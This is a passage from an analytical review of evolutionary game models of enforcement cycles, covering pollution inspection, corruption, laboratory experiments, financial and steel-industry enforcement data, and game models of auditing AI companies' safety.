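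Other researchers have adapted the approach. In *Research on the Evolutionary Game of Safety Supervision in Coal Mining Enterprises*, Wang, Xie and colleagues study managers and workers inside mining companies and compare fixed rewards and penalties with variable ones. In *System Dynamics Model for High-Speed Railway Operation Safety Supervision System*, Li, Zhang and colleagues apply a similar model to Chinese high-speed rail.

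*Environmental Policy Regulation and Corporate Compliance in a Spatial Evolutionary Game Model* (Salomão and da Silva Rocha, 2018) derives the payoffs of a pollution game from firms' production decisions before turning to spatial networks. A firm that emits e units with technology β earns e − e²/β and causes damage of βe². Compliant firms choose the clean technology, β = 1, and account for the damage when deciding how much to emit. Polluters choose the cheaper, dirtier technology, β = 2. If an auditor inspects a polluter, the polluter pays a fine equal to the damage, so it cuts its emissions from 1 to 0.2.

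An auditor's payoff is the firm's contribution to social welfare, minus 0.48 for an inspection:

| | Auditor inspects | Auditor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pollutes | firm 0.1, auditor −0.38 | firm 0.5, auditor −1.5 |
| Firm complies | firm 0.1875, auditor −0.355 | firm 0.1875, auditor 0.125 |

With x as the violation rate and y as the inspection rate, the replicator equations are:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.3125 − 0.4y)

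dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1.6x − 0.48)

A firm gains 0.3125 by polluting if it is not inspected, and an inspection lowers a polluter's payoff by 0.4. Inspecting a polluter improves welfare by 1.6 before subtracting the cost of the inspection. In equilibrium, 30 per cent of firms pollute and 78 per cent of auditors inspect. The inspection rate has to be this high because the fine is mild and leaves a caught polluter only 0.0875 worse off than a compliant firm.

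Salomão and da Silva Rocha start with 65 per cent of firms polluting and 35 per cent of auditors inspecting. On the resulting orbit, the violation rate ranges from about 5 to 71 per cent and the inspection rate from about 9 to almost 100 per cent.

The least convincing part of the model is its assumption that auditors copy colleagues who achieve better results for society. An auditor who doesn't inspect a polluter causes a loss of 1.5 but doesn't see it, because only an inspection would reveal the pollution.

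### Penalties that rise with violations

Suppose the loss from being caught is proportional to the violation rate and is still 0.4 when 30 per cent of firms pollute. The bracket in the first equation becomes 0.3125 − 1.33xy. If 60 per cent of firms pollute, the loss is 0.8, and violations start to fall once 39 per cent of auditors inspect instead of 78 per cent. If only 5 per cent pollute, the loss is less than 0.07, so violations rise again even if every auditor inspects. The penalty therefore moves the violation rate away from both extremes. Small swings almost disappear within one cycle, and both rates settle at the old equilibrium.

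However, average violations stay at 30 per cent, because the auditors' payoffs still determine them. The scheme is also most lenient towards a firm that breaks the rules while nearly everyone else complies. Courts might object to a fine that depends on what other firms did.

The regulator also needs recent figures. If it bases the penalty on a violation rate more than about an eighth of a cycle old, small swings grow instead of dying out. For a ten-year cycle, that is about 15 months.

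Enforcement that responds gradually can cause cycles by itself. In *Tripartite System Dynamics of Cooperation Ecological Resources and Adaptive Regulation*, Liu, Li and Hua (2026) model a regulator that steps up its intervention when cooperation or the state of a shared natural resource falls short of a target. In some settings, intervention, cooperation and the resource settle into a limit cycle, which they call a "crackdown-rebound policy trap". Their model is about people who use a common resource, whose slow recovery adds a delay that the inspection game lacks.

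A fixed inspection rate avoids the problem of timing. *Policy Making for a Mixed Strategy Game between Taxpayers and Tax Authorities* reports that a target for the inspection rate eliminates oscillations in a model of tax evasion. A fixed rate also rules out cycles in the pollution model, but firms comply only if the rate is above about 78 per cent.

### Inspectors who take bribes

Cycles can also occur when officials check every firm but some officials are corrupt. *Green Licenses and Environmental Corruption* (Antoci, Borghesi and Iannucci, 2016) models officials who decide whether firms deserve an environmental licence. Corrupt officials take bribes from violators and extort money from compliant firms. An anti-corruption agency catches some of these officials.

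One of their simulations has these expected payoffs, rounded and without the official's wage:

| | Honest official | Corrupt official |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | firm −111, official 0 | firm −150, official 49 |
| Firm violates | firm −160, official 0 | firm −98, official −40 |

When most firms comply, officials can profit by extorting them, so officials turn corrupt. Complying then costs a firm more than violating and paying a bribe, so violations spread. But officials who take bribes from violators risk heavy penalties, so they become honest again. They fine violators, firms go back to complying, and the cycle repeats. On average, 45 per cent of firms comply and 52 per cent of officials are honest.

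As in the inspection game, a penalty on one side changes the average behaviour of the other. If the fine that honest officials impose on violators doubles, average compliance stays at 45 per cent, but the average share of honest officials falls to 20 per cent. If the penalty for accepting a bribe from a violator doubles instead, average compliance rises to 76 per cent, and the share of honest officials does not change.

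With other payoffs, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. The ordinary fine is then too low to deter violations, but firms that pay bribes risk a much larger penalty from the anti-corruption agency, so firms violate when officials are honest and comply when officials are corrupt. Antoci and colleagues show that in this case, higher penalties and better detection never raise average compliance and sometimes lower it. A government would need to know which cycle it was in before choosing a policy.

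Antoci and colleagues also find two cases without cycles, in which the outcome depends on the starting point. In one, an industry ends up either with compliant firms and honest officials or with violators and corrupt officials, so two industries with identical rules could have permanently different compliance records.

### Adding a third party

Some models add a third population. *Multiparty Evolutionary Game Model in Coal Mine Safety Management and Its Application* does this for mining, and *Who pays for urban environment management?* (Han, Wang and Ikemba, 2026) does it for pollution control in Chengdu, China, where a technology company monitors polluters.

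Han and colleagues model a government, a monitoring company and polluters. The government decides whether to buy monitoring from the company, and the company decides whether to offer a basic or an improved service. Polluters decide whether to pay the company for advice. If a polluter pays, the company reports it only after finding violations in several consecutive periods. Han and colleagues want all three to settle in a state where the government buys the improved service and polluters take the advice.

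With the model's values, reporting after three consecutive violations leads to an average of 4.2 fines. At 1.5 per fine, the government collects 6.3 and pays 5 for the service, so it keeps buying. At 1 per fine, it would collect 4.2 and stop buying. The desired state therefore depends on polluters continuing to break the rules. In the model, the probability of a violation stays at 51 per cent per period even for polluters that take the advice.

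Han and colleagues then vary the fine by multiplying it by 3 − 0.5a, where a is the share of polluters that take advice. They report that the system reaches the desired state with basic fines of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, all of which were too low before. But the multiplier never falls below 2.5, which turns a basic fine of 0.6 into at least 1.5, and a fixed fine of 1.5 was already enough. Higher fines could therefore explain the whole improvement, so the simulations don't show that varying the fine helps.

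Variable fines also fail to prevent cycles in some settings. When Han and colleagues change how many consecutive violations trigger a report, some simulations oscillate and others settle in a different state. They then adjust the multiplier until the system returns to the desired state.

The comparison model without advice has a more basic problem. In the state labeled ideal, the government buys monitoring and every polluter responds passively. With the chosen values, cleaning up costs a polluter 3 per violation, and doing nothing costs about 2.15 in expected fines and lost reputation.

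### Where the numbers come from

Most of the payoffs in these models are illustrative. Scholz left measuring real payoffs to later work. Salomão and da Silva Rocha set the inspection cost at 30 per cent of the highest cost at which inspections can be worthwhile, and Antoci and colleagues use a different set of values for each type of behaviour they want to show.

Han and colleagues use more data, including Chengdu's 2024 records of inspections and pollution events. But they could not directly measure environmental harm, lost business credentials or social prestige, so they chose values for these partly based on the conditions for a stable outcome. A simulation that stabilizes with these values confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about whether enforcement in Chengdu would be stable.

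None of these four models uses payoffs estimated from a history of violations and inspections. Their time units also have no set real-world length. Near the equilibrium, a cycle in the pollution model takes about 41 time units, which could be weeks or months. Doubling all payoffs would halve that time without changing the equilibrium, so the model cannot predict how many years a cycle lasts.

Liu, Xiao and their co-authors treat oscillation as a real pattern that needs explaining, whereas Han and colleagues and the tax study treat it as a fault to remove. A policy that stabilises a model is useful only if the real system oscillates for the same reason. To test that, researchers would have to fit the model's payoffs to one part of an enforcement record and predict the rest, including the delay between peaks in violations and peaks in inspections. In the inspection game, that delay is about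 a quarter of a cycle when the swings are small.

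## Have cycles been observed in experiments and in real enforcement?

In laboratory experiments, groups of players cycle in the direction the models predict. Real enforcement also rises and falls, but none of the records below shows that firms and inspectors cause the swings themselves, because crashes, recessions and elections could also explain them.

### What a cycle would look like in data

If the inspection game is producing a cycle, inspections should peak after violations do. On a graph with the violation rate on the horizontal axis and the inspection rate on the vertical axis, the industry would move anticlockwise around a centre. If a scandal raised both rates at once, the industry would instead move up and down a line. The loop should also repeat without an outside event to restart it.

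Other causes can make enforcement rise and fall too, but they leave different traces:

| Cause of the swings | Usual order of events | What sets the timing |
|---|---|---|
| The game itself | violations rise, then inspections | payoffs and the speed at which each side reacts |
| Crises | a crash or disaster, then new rules and inspections | the date of the crisis |
| The business cycle | a change in output, then in violations, enforcement or both | booms and recessions |
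| Elections | a change of government, then of budgets and priorities | the electoral calendar |

Another problem is that violation records usually contain only the violations that inspectors found. In the earlier example of the inspection game, 20 per cent of firms are in violation at the end of the neglect phase and again at the end of the crackdown. If inspectors visit 19 per cent of firms at the first point and 64 per cent at the second, they find about 4 violators per 100 firms and then 13. Recorded violations more than triple, although actual violations are the same. Recorded violations also peak later than actual ones, which hides part of the delay researchers would look for.

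Dividing the violations found by the number of inspections solves this problem only if inspectors choose firms at random. If they visit the firms they suspect most, this rate is a poor estimate of violations in the rest of the industry.

### Cycles in games between two populations

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sees every choice. *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2012) reanalysed twelve games in which one population gains when the two choices match and the other gains when they differ. The inspection game has the same structure.

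The data came from experiments by Selten and Chmura with 864 people in 108 groups. Each group had two populations of four players, who played a random opponent from the other population in each of 200 rounds. To count cycles, Xu and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the graph. They added 1 each time a group crossed the line in one direction and subtracted 1 each time it crossed in the other. If a group moves at random, the crossings tend to cancel out.

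In all twelve games, the average group moved in the predicted direction, and the result was statistically significant in eleven. Groups completed 1.3 to 12 net cycles on average, depending on the game, so one cycle took about 17 to 150 rounds. Neither the number of cycles nor their size differed significantly between the first and second hundred rounds.

The replicator equation also predicted which games would have faster cycles, although it overestimated their speed by a factor of 6 to about 20. This error is not a serious problem, because the standard equation doesn't specify how its unit of time relates to one round of an experiment. An adjusted version, which divides payoff differences by the average payoff, came within a factor of 2.5 of the observed speed in every game.

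Xu and colleagues see the constant size of the cycles as support for the replicator models, which predict closed orbits here. But large random shocks could also keep a group circling when it would otherwise spiral in to the equilibrium. The shocks are large because the population's rate moves by 25 percentage points when one of four players changes strategy. The experiments therefore show that the populations circle, but not whether the circling would continue in a large population with little randomness.

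Two related studies make it more likely that payoffs cause the rotation. In *Do cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously?*, Xu and Wang (2012) found persistent cycles in rock, paper, scissors even though players chose at the same time and saw only their own results. In *Evolutionary Rotation in Switching Incentive Zero-Sum Games*, Wang and Xu (2012) changed the payoffs during play, and the direction and strength of the rotation changed with them. A habit that players brought into the laboratory would probably not change this way.

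### Contributing, defecting and staying out

The optional public goods game predicts a different cycle, from contributors to defectors to non-participants and back. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) tested this with 280 biology students in 20 groups of 14, in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*. Semmann's doctoral thesis, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), describes the experiment in detail.

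In each of 57 rounds, a computer invited six of the 14 students to play. Each could stay out and receive €1.25, or join and then contribute either €1.25 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.6 and divided it equally among those who had joined. A player therefore got back more than €1.25 from their own contribution in a group of two or three, and less in a larger group. Players chose before they knew how many others had joined.

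For the first seven rounds, the experimenters showed players false decisions by the others. Some groups saw mostly defectors, some mostly contributors and some mostly non-participants. In round eight, the most common strategy in each case was the one the model predicted. This is stronger evidence than a record of spontaneous swings, because the experimenters changed what players believed about the others and then observed the response.

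The screen showed real decisions for the remaining 50 rounds. Whenever the most common strategy changed, either of two others could replace it, so about half the changes would follow the predicted order by chance. The predicted changes were significantly more frequent than the others.

Average behaviour was also close to the theory, though not identical:

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participants, share of all players | at least 42% | 33% |
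| Contributors, share of those who joined | 38% | 43% |
| Defectors, share of those who joined | 62% | 57% |
| Contributor's average payoff | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Defector's average payoff | €1.25 | €1.46 |

As the model predicts, the public goods game left contributors hardly better off than if they had stayed out.

Averaged over all 20 groups, the three strategies barely changed between rounds 21 to 35 and rounds 36 to 50. The groups were cycling out of step, so their swings cancelled out. To make the cycle visible, Semmann had to line the groups up at the round in which a chosen strategy reached its maximum. (That strategy was bound to decline afterwards, but the order in which the other two rose was not guaranteed.)

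The experiment had no punishers, so it supports only the part of the theory in which players escape from defectors by leaving.

### Peer or pool punishment

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) added punishers to the optional game and tested the prediction that an enforcement fund lasts only if it also fines second-order free riders.

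Their 100 players formed 20 groups of five. A player could stay out for €0.40 or join and decide whether to contribute €0.50, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1. Peer punishers paid €0.50 to fine one offender €1 after seeing the contributions. Pool punishers paid €0.50 in advance, and each such payment cost every offender €1. Six groups had only peer punishment, six had only pool punishment and eight had both. After two practice games, each group played ten rounds in which only defectors paid fines and 15 in which second-order free riders paid them too.

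In the pool-only groups, few players supported the fund in the first ten rounds, but many more did once second-order free riders had to pay fines. In the groups with both systems, most players chose pool punishment in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

Once all five players pay into the fund, a player who stops paying saves €0.50 but pays €4 in fines. In the pool-only groups, however, average earnings fell to about €0.51 per round, compared with the €1.05 players could have earned if everyone had contributed and nobody had punished.

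The result agrees with the models in which fines on second-order free riders stop the cycle, but the evidence that the cycle stopped is limited. Fifteen rounds are too few to rule out a later collapse, and ten are too few to see whether the fund would have appeared and disappeared without these fines. The stricter rule also always came second, so part of the change could reflect learning. The experimenters imposed that rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether players would have adopted it on their own.

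### Do higher penalties reduce violations or inspections?

According to Tsebelis's paradox, a higher penalty reduces inspections and leaves violations unchanged. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design for testing this. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments with 196 people.

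Half the participants could steal from another participant, and the other half could inspect them. A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points on each inspection and earned 10 if it revealed a theft. After 15 periods, the fine rose from 6 points to 25 in the first experiment and fell from 25 to 6 in the second.

The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the periods:

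| Fine and experiment | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 6 points, second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| 25 points, first | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25 points, second | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

The higher fine reduced inspections, as Tsebelis expected, but by much less than the equilibrium requires, so theft fell too.

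Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. In their simulations, players whose decisions were about half random matched the human data best. Players without this randomness produced large swings in theft and inspection, which quickly faded as randomness increased. If their explanation is right, theft and inspection among real people should cycle only weakly.

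Slow learning could explain the same results. In the first experiment, with the low fine and about 52 per cent of inspectors inspecting, a thief earned about 2 points on average after fines. An inspection earned about 1 point, since roughly 60 per cent of those inspected had stolen. Potential thieves could have earned more by stealing more often, and inspectors by inspecting more often. With the high fine, a theft lost about 4 points on average and an inspection lost about 1, so both groups could have earned more by acting less often. Behaviour was still far from a point where neither side had a reason to change, and 15 periods may have been too few to reach it.

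The inspection experiments also had too few rounds to look for cycles. Even the fastest of the twelve games that Xu and colleagues studied took about 17 rounds to complete one net cycle. The inspection experiments are therefore better evidence of a penalty's short-run effect than of whether that effect lasts. In the replicator model, violations also fall at first after a penalty increase, but then they return.

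### Financial rules after a crisis

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret because "regulation" can mean the rules, their enforcement or firms' compliance, and one can change without the others. A regulator can stop enforcing a law that the legislature has kept, and firms' compliance can rise or fall while the law stays the same.

The best-known argument for a cycle concerns how strict the rules are. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve" in which a financial crisis angers the public, legislators pass strict laws, and the industry gradually weakens them once public attention fades. He explains the weakening with Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, which holds that small, well-organised groups tend to defeat large, diffuse ones. In this case, banks keep lobbying after most depositors and investors have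 lost interest.

His examples cover three centuries:

- After the South Sea Bubble burst in 1720, Parliament banned joint-stock companies without a royal charter. The ban lasted until industrialists and railway promoters needed to raise large amounts of capital.
- After the crash of 1929, the US Congress passed federal securities laws and separated commercial banks from the business of underwriting securities. These laws remained largely intact until the 1980s.
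- After the crisis of 2008, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Deregulation began with another law only two years later, and legislators eventually raised the size at which a bank faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion.

The strict phase lasted about two years in one case, half a century in another and longer in the third. These examples show that reforms can erode, but they do not form a cycle of predictable length. Coffee also finds no comparable retreat in Europe after 2008. He suggests that no single election can give one party control of European policy, whereas a party that wins power in the United States can reverse its opponent's reforms.

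A historical study by Dagher supports part of this account. *Financial Regulatory Actions over the Cycle* (Berenberg-Gossler and Pina) cites it as descriptive evidence that financial regulation tends to weaken during booms and strengthen after busts.

The legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that regulation works more like a ratchet, because laws passed in a crisis are hard to repeal and new ones accumulate on top of them. Counts of the restrictions in financial rules also rose before 2008, when Coffee's curve would suggest a decline. But these counts are weak evidence against Coffee, because they give a minor reporting duty the same weight as a ban on a whole line of business, so they can rise even when regulation is loosening overall.

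Coffee's own evidence partly fits a ratchet. He writes that the weakened rules are still better than those in force before 2008, and that the Securities Act of 1933 has survived many relaxations. Rules can therefore loosen at times and still grow stricter over the long run, and the disagreement is partly about which of these patterns to look at.

Even if Coffee is right, his cycle differs from the one in the inspection game. Inspectors in the game relax because they find few violations, while in his account lawmakers relax because the public has stopped paying attention, whatever firms are doing. He reports that risky practices such as complex securitisations were returning while the rules were being loosened. If looser rules make the next crash more likely, the crash becomes part of a loop, but showing this would require evidence that the looser rules caused the crash and didn't just precede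 it.

### Financial enforcement over the business cycle

Written rules are also a poor guide to how often regulators use them. After 2008, Congress ordered limits on incentive pay in finance, but Coffee notes that regulators drafted rules and never adopted them. Berenberg-Gossler and Pina therefore study what regulators did. They collected 9,750 actions against US investment advisers between 1990 and 2019 and assigned each to the state where the misconduct took place. Their main measures are the number of actions and the total fines, both relative to employment in the state's financial sector.

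Regulators took fewer actions after booms and more after busts. Because strict enforcement might itself slow the local economy, Berenberg-Gossler and Pina isolate the economy's effect using changes in national military spending, which affect some states more than others for reasons that have little to do with financial misconduct. When this spending raised a state's output, state regulators took fewer actions for up to five years, while federal regulators took more. Fines followed a similar pattern, although the federal increase was not statistically significant. The main results held when they accounted for elections and government shutdowns.

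This is the strongest causal evidence here on financial enforcement, but it identifies a cause outside the game. It also does not show whether misconduct changed, because an action requires both an offence and a regulator who pursues it. Berenberg-Gossler and Pina acknowledge that they cannot distinguish more misconduct from stricter enforcement. A fall in state actions during a boom could mean that advisers behaved better, or that regulators became less vigilant as misconduct increased.

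The early part of the record is probably incomplete as well. It leaves out advisers who stopped filing before 2001, and some advisers only had to disclose actions from the previous ten years. This makes it hard to compare enforcement in the 1990s with enforcement in later decades.

### Steel plants and their inspectors

Pollution data allow a more direct test because they record both compliance and enforcement at individual plants. In *Compliance and Enforcement*, Gray and Deily (1996) followed 41 US steel plants from 1980 to 1989. They counted a plant as compliant only if it met air pollution rules in all four quarters of a year, which happened in 38 per cent of cases.

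The study found both links that the inspection game depends on. Plants were more likely to comply if regulators had taken action against them in the previous two years, and regulators took fewer actions against plants they could expect to comply.

Gray and Deily found that previous enforcement of any kind multiplied a plant's odds of compliance by about 12, and a previous inspection by about 3. But 96 per cent of the 326 plant-years had some enforcement in the previous two years, so the first estimate depends on only about 13 plant-years that had none. When Gray and Deily instead used the amount of enforcement that a plant could expect, the effect on compliance was positive but not statistically significant.

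A plant that had complied the year before faced about a third fewer enforcement actions. Some of these actions, such as phone calls and orders, may follow automatically from a violation. For inspections alone, compliance in the previous year made no significant difference, though predicted compliance did.

Two such links do not guarantee a lasting cycle. Suppose compliance falls 10 points below normal, and the regulator's response raises it to 5 points above normal two years later. If the regulator then relaxes in proportion, compliance falls to 2.5 points below normal after another two years. The swings soon disappear unless the response is much stronger or something keeps disturbing the system.

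The feedback measured in the study also differs slightly from the game's. Regulators responded to the records or characteristics of individual plants, as in Scholz's model, whereas inspectors in the game respond to the violation rate of the whole industry. Gray and Deily's statistical model removes changes that affect all plants in the same year, so it would also remove an industry-wide cycle.

Evidence from other fields is similarly incomplete. Gray and Deily describe a study of US workplace safety by Bartel and Thomas, which found that more frequent inspections raised compliance across industries but that average compliance had no significant effect on inspections, so the second half of the cycle was missing. Shimshack and Ward (2002) found that fines raised compliance more than inspections did, which had only a weak effect. If a regulator reduced inspections but kept imposing heavy fines,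 violations might not return as the simple model predicts.

### Separating the game's cycle from outside causes

The steel industry also shows how the effects of a recession can resemble part of the game's cycle. *Enforcement of pollution regulations in a declining industry* (Deily and Gray, 1991) found that the US Environmental Protection Agency took fewer actions against plants that were likely to close and major local employers. The 1996 study found that plants likely to close were also less likely to comply. A slump that threatened many plants could therefore raise violations and reduce enforcement at the same time. This would look like the neglect phase of the inspection game, but the cause would be the slump, not inspectors relaxing because violations were rare.

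The delay between peaks in enforcement and violations could help tell these explanations apart. If a slump drives both, violations should peak at about the time enforcement is lowest, half a cycle from its peak. The inspection game predicts a delay of a quarter of a cycle for small swings. But if regulators need a year to hire staff or firms need two years to install equipment, a slump could produce almost any delay, so timing alone would not settle the question.

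A convincing test would need inspectors to visit randomly chosen firms, so that the share of visits that find a violation reflects actual compliance. It would also need separate records for many regions, because their cycles might cancel out in a national average. Researchers could then control for output, elections and accidents, and count the remaining loops using Xu and colleagues' method. If penalties or inspection costs changed in only some regions, researchers could also test the model's predictions about how the swings there should change.

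None of the field studies above does this. Coffee's examples depend on crises, Berenberg-Gossler and Pina's record does not measure misconduct separately from enforcement, and Gray and Deily did not test for oscillation. Ten years of steel data would also cover a ten-year cycle only once, too little to show that the pattern repeats.

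## Do models of AI safety regulation produce cycles?

Some models produce cycles, mainly when the people who check AI products gain only from finding unsafe ones. These checkers lose interest once most products are safe, and developers can then neglect safety again. If checkers earn money for reliable work whatever they find, safety is more likely to last.

Most of these models use illustrative payoffs and assume that players imitate whoever does better, as in the inspection game. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because Paolo Bova of Teesside University is an author of every evolutionary model below and several of the models share payoffs.

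### State regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three populations. Users decide whether to adopt an AI product, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules.

A user gains 4 from a safe product and 4ε from an unsafe one, where ε is negative if unsafe products do more harm than good. Safety costs a developer 0.5. If the regulator enforces the rules, a developer pays a fine of 1.5 when users adopt its unsafe product. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus the expense of imposing any fines. The regulator also receives 4 whenever users adopt a product, for instance from a sales tax.

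In the basic version, the regulator receives this income whether or not it enforces the rules, so it saves money by doing nothing. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, and users stay away if unsafe products harm them. There is no cycle because enforcement is never worthwhile for the regulator, even with a higher fine.

Alalawi and colleagues then add a government reward for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches. In their simulations, the reward exceeds the expense of imposing the fine by 1.5. If all users adopt, the replicator equations become:

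dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.5 − 1.5y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1.5x − 0.5)

Here x is the share of developers that are unsafe and y is the share of regulators that enforce the rules. The equations are those of the inspection game with different numbers. At the rest point, a third of developers are unsafe and a third of regulators enforce the rules. The populations follow closed orbits around this point, not the "stable limit cycle" that Alalawi and colleagues describe.

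Tsebelis's paradox also applies here. Doubling the fine would halve average enforcement but leave the average share of unsafe developers at a third, whereas doubling the regulators' net reward would halve that share.

The cycle lasts only if users keep adopting. Over a full cycle, two thirds of developers are safe on average, so users benefit from adopting as long as the harm from an unsafe product is less than twice the benefit from a safe one. Even then, poor starting conditions can lead users to stop adopting permanently. Of the paper's six simulations, two cycled and three ended with no adoption, no enforcement and unsafe developers.

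The sixth appeared to settle with trusting users, safe developers and no enforcement. The paper lists this state as stable under some conditions, but its own stability formula implies that it is unstable. A developer that faces no enforcement saves 0.5 by cutting corners, so the state can last a long time but not permanently.

#### Users who trust only effective regulators

In a further version, users know each regulator's reputation and adopt a product only if its regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that stops enforcing saves 0.5 but loses 4 in income. Regulators therefore do better by enforcing even when every developer is safe, and the model settles into a stable state with trust, enforcement and safe products instead of cycling.

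This solution fails if enforcement is expensive. At a cost of 5, a regulator loses 1 by enforcing when all developers are safe, so it stops. If the net reward for catching an unsafe developer is larger than 1, enforcement becomes worthwhile again once enough developers are unsafe. In simulations by Alalawi and colleagues with 100 players in each population, the cycle returns when the reward is high enough and unsafe products still have some value to users. If unsafe products are harmful, users do not adopt at all.

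In the model, regulators copy one another and users can compare them, so it fits private inspection firms better than a national agency. It also assumes that reputations are accurate and free to look up.

### Private auditors

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a government that wants AI companies to undergo thorough audits but cannot tell thorough auditors from superficial ones. The model has 50 auditors and 50 companies.

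The companies race to bring a new AI product to market. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60 per cent risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Two safe companies each get a payoff of 49, more than the 30 that two unsafe ones each get, but a safe company with an unsafe rival loses the race and gets −1.

A thorough audit has a 0.6 probability of detecting an unsafe company and, if it does, slows the company to half the safe speed. Safety then becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A superficial audit detects nothing, but it gives the auditor a payoff 1 higher than a thorough audit does.

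The government can pay auditors 1.2 per company in either of two ways. Under what Bova and colleagues call Adversarial Incentives, it pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught. Under Vigilant Incentives, it pays every auditor but takes the money back if an unsafe company slips through. Companies see how thorough their auditor is before they act, so they can also be safe only when they face a thorough one. The auditors' payoffs are:

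| What companies do | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, superficial auditor | Vigilant, thorough auditor | Vigilant, superficial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With bounties, superficial auditors do better in every row, so the model settles on superficial audits and unsafe companies. Bova and colleagues explain that thorough audits deter the very behaviour that would earn a bounty. In this example, the bounty is also too small. Even if every company is unsafe, a thorough auditor expects to earn only 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 from the bounty, less than the extra cost of 1 for a thorough audit.

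A bounty above 1.67 would cover that cost while companies were unsafe. If companies could only be always safe or always unsafe, such a bounty could start the inspection game's cycle, in which thorough audits spread, companies become safe, and auditors give up thorough audits again. Bova and colleagues do not expect larger bounties to help, because companies that adapt to their auditor are safe when the auditor is thorough, so thorough auditors find no violations.

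Vigilant payments work better because a thorough auditor earns more than a superficial one when companies adapt to their auditor. Any payment above 1 is enough. Most auditors then become thorough when the risks justify it, but relapses still occur:

1. While all auditors are thorough, companies that adapt and companies that are always safe behave identically. By chance, the always-safe ones can take over.
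2. Superficial auditors now earn 1.2 and thorough ones 0.2, because there are no unsafe companies to miss. Auditors become complacent.
3. Once audits are superficial, unsafe companies do better and spread.
4. Companies that adapt to their auditor behave just like unsafe ones at this stage, so they can also become common. Superficial auditors then lose their payments, and thorough audits return.

The first step resembles the drift that slowly replaces punishers with second-order free riders in the public goods game. Bova and colleagues don't present the sequence as a regular cycle. Their method assumes very rare mutations, as Traulsen and Hauert's calculation does, and gives the share of time spent in each state, but not when each state occurs or how long it lasts.

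Payments can be too high. Above about 2.8, thorough audits would be profitable even against companies that are always unsafe. Such audits would then also spread where the risk of disaster is low and society would gain from faster development, by the model's measure of welfare.

Paying auditors has a smaller benefit with 10 AI companies than with 50, whereas having only 10 auditors makes no difference. In an earlier version of the study (2023), Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large AI companies may plan further ahead than small ones and imitate others less.

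### Users who check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who do the checking themselves, and treats trust as a decision to check less often. A user and a developer meet for ten rounds, and the user chooses among five strategies. In three of these, users begin by adopting the product and checking it, and they stop adopting it if they find that it is unsafe. In two of those three, users also check only a quarter of the time once they have seen three safe or three unsafe rounds in a row.

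Safety costs the developer 0.5 per round, and an unsafe developer pays a penalty of 0.1 when a user adopts its product. If each check costs 0.5, the average payoffs per round are:

| User's strategy | User, safe developer | Developer, safe | User, unsafe developer | Developer, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts, never checks | 4 | 3.5 | −0.8 | 3.9 |
| Never adopts | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
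| Checks every round | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Checks less after three safe rounds | 3.76 | 3.5 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Checks less after three unsafe rounds | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.32 | 0.39 |

The incentives resemble those of the inspection game. When developers are safe, users save money by not checking. If more than about 89 per cent of users adopt blindly and the rest check, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones. As unsafe products spread, checking becomes worthwhile again.

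Bashir and colleagues solve the replicator equations numerically, starting with equal shares of all strategies. When the checking cost is 0.5, the shares of blind adopters, checkers and safe developers all oscillate. They link these oscillations to a mixed state of blind adopters and people who never adopt. Under their condition, that state exists only if the penalty is at least as large as the cost of safety, but the penalty here is much smaller.

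The payoffs imply another rest point, where 89 per cent of users are blind adopters, 11 per cent check less after three unsafe rounds, and 49 per cent of developers are safe. The paper rules out this combination, but its formula allows it when unsafe products do harm. The cycle therefore has a clear cause, but it differs from the one the paper gives.

The other two runs differ only in the cost of checking. When the cost is low, all developers soon become safe and many users keep checking. This probably can't last, because blind adopters still do slightly better than users who check, and their share must eventually pass 89 per cent. The apparently stable state could be one phase of a very slow cycle.

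When each check lowers a user's payoff by 1, the system collapses. Users adopt without checking until developers exploit them. With these payoffs, adoption is worthwhile only if more than one developer in six is safe. Once the share falls below that, users who never adopt take over the population, and no developer has a reason to invest in safety.

When the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, safe products and universal adoption are stable without any checks. With a penalty of 1, for example, a developer earns 3.5 from a safe product and 3 from an unsafe one when the user adopts without checking. But this model imposes the penalty automatically whenever a user adopts an unsafe product. If an inspector had to discover the violation first, the inspection game's problem would return.

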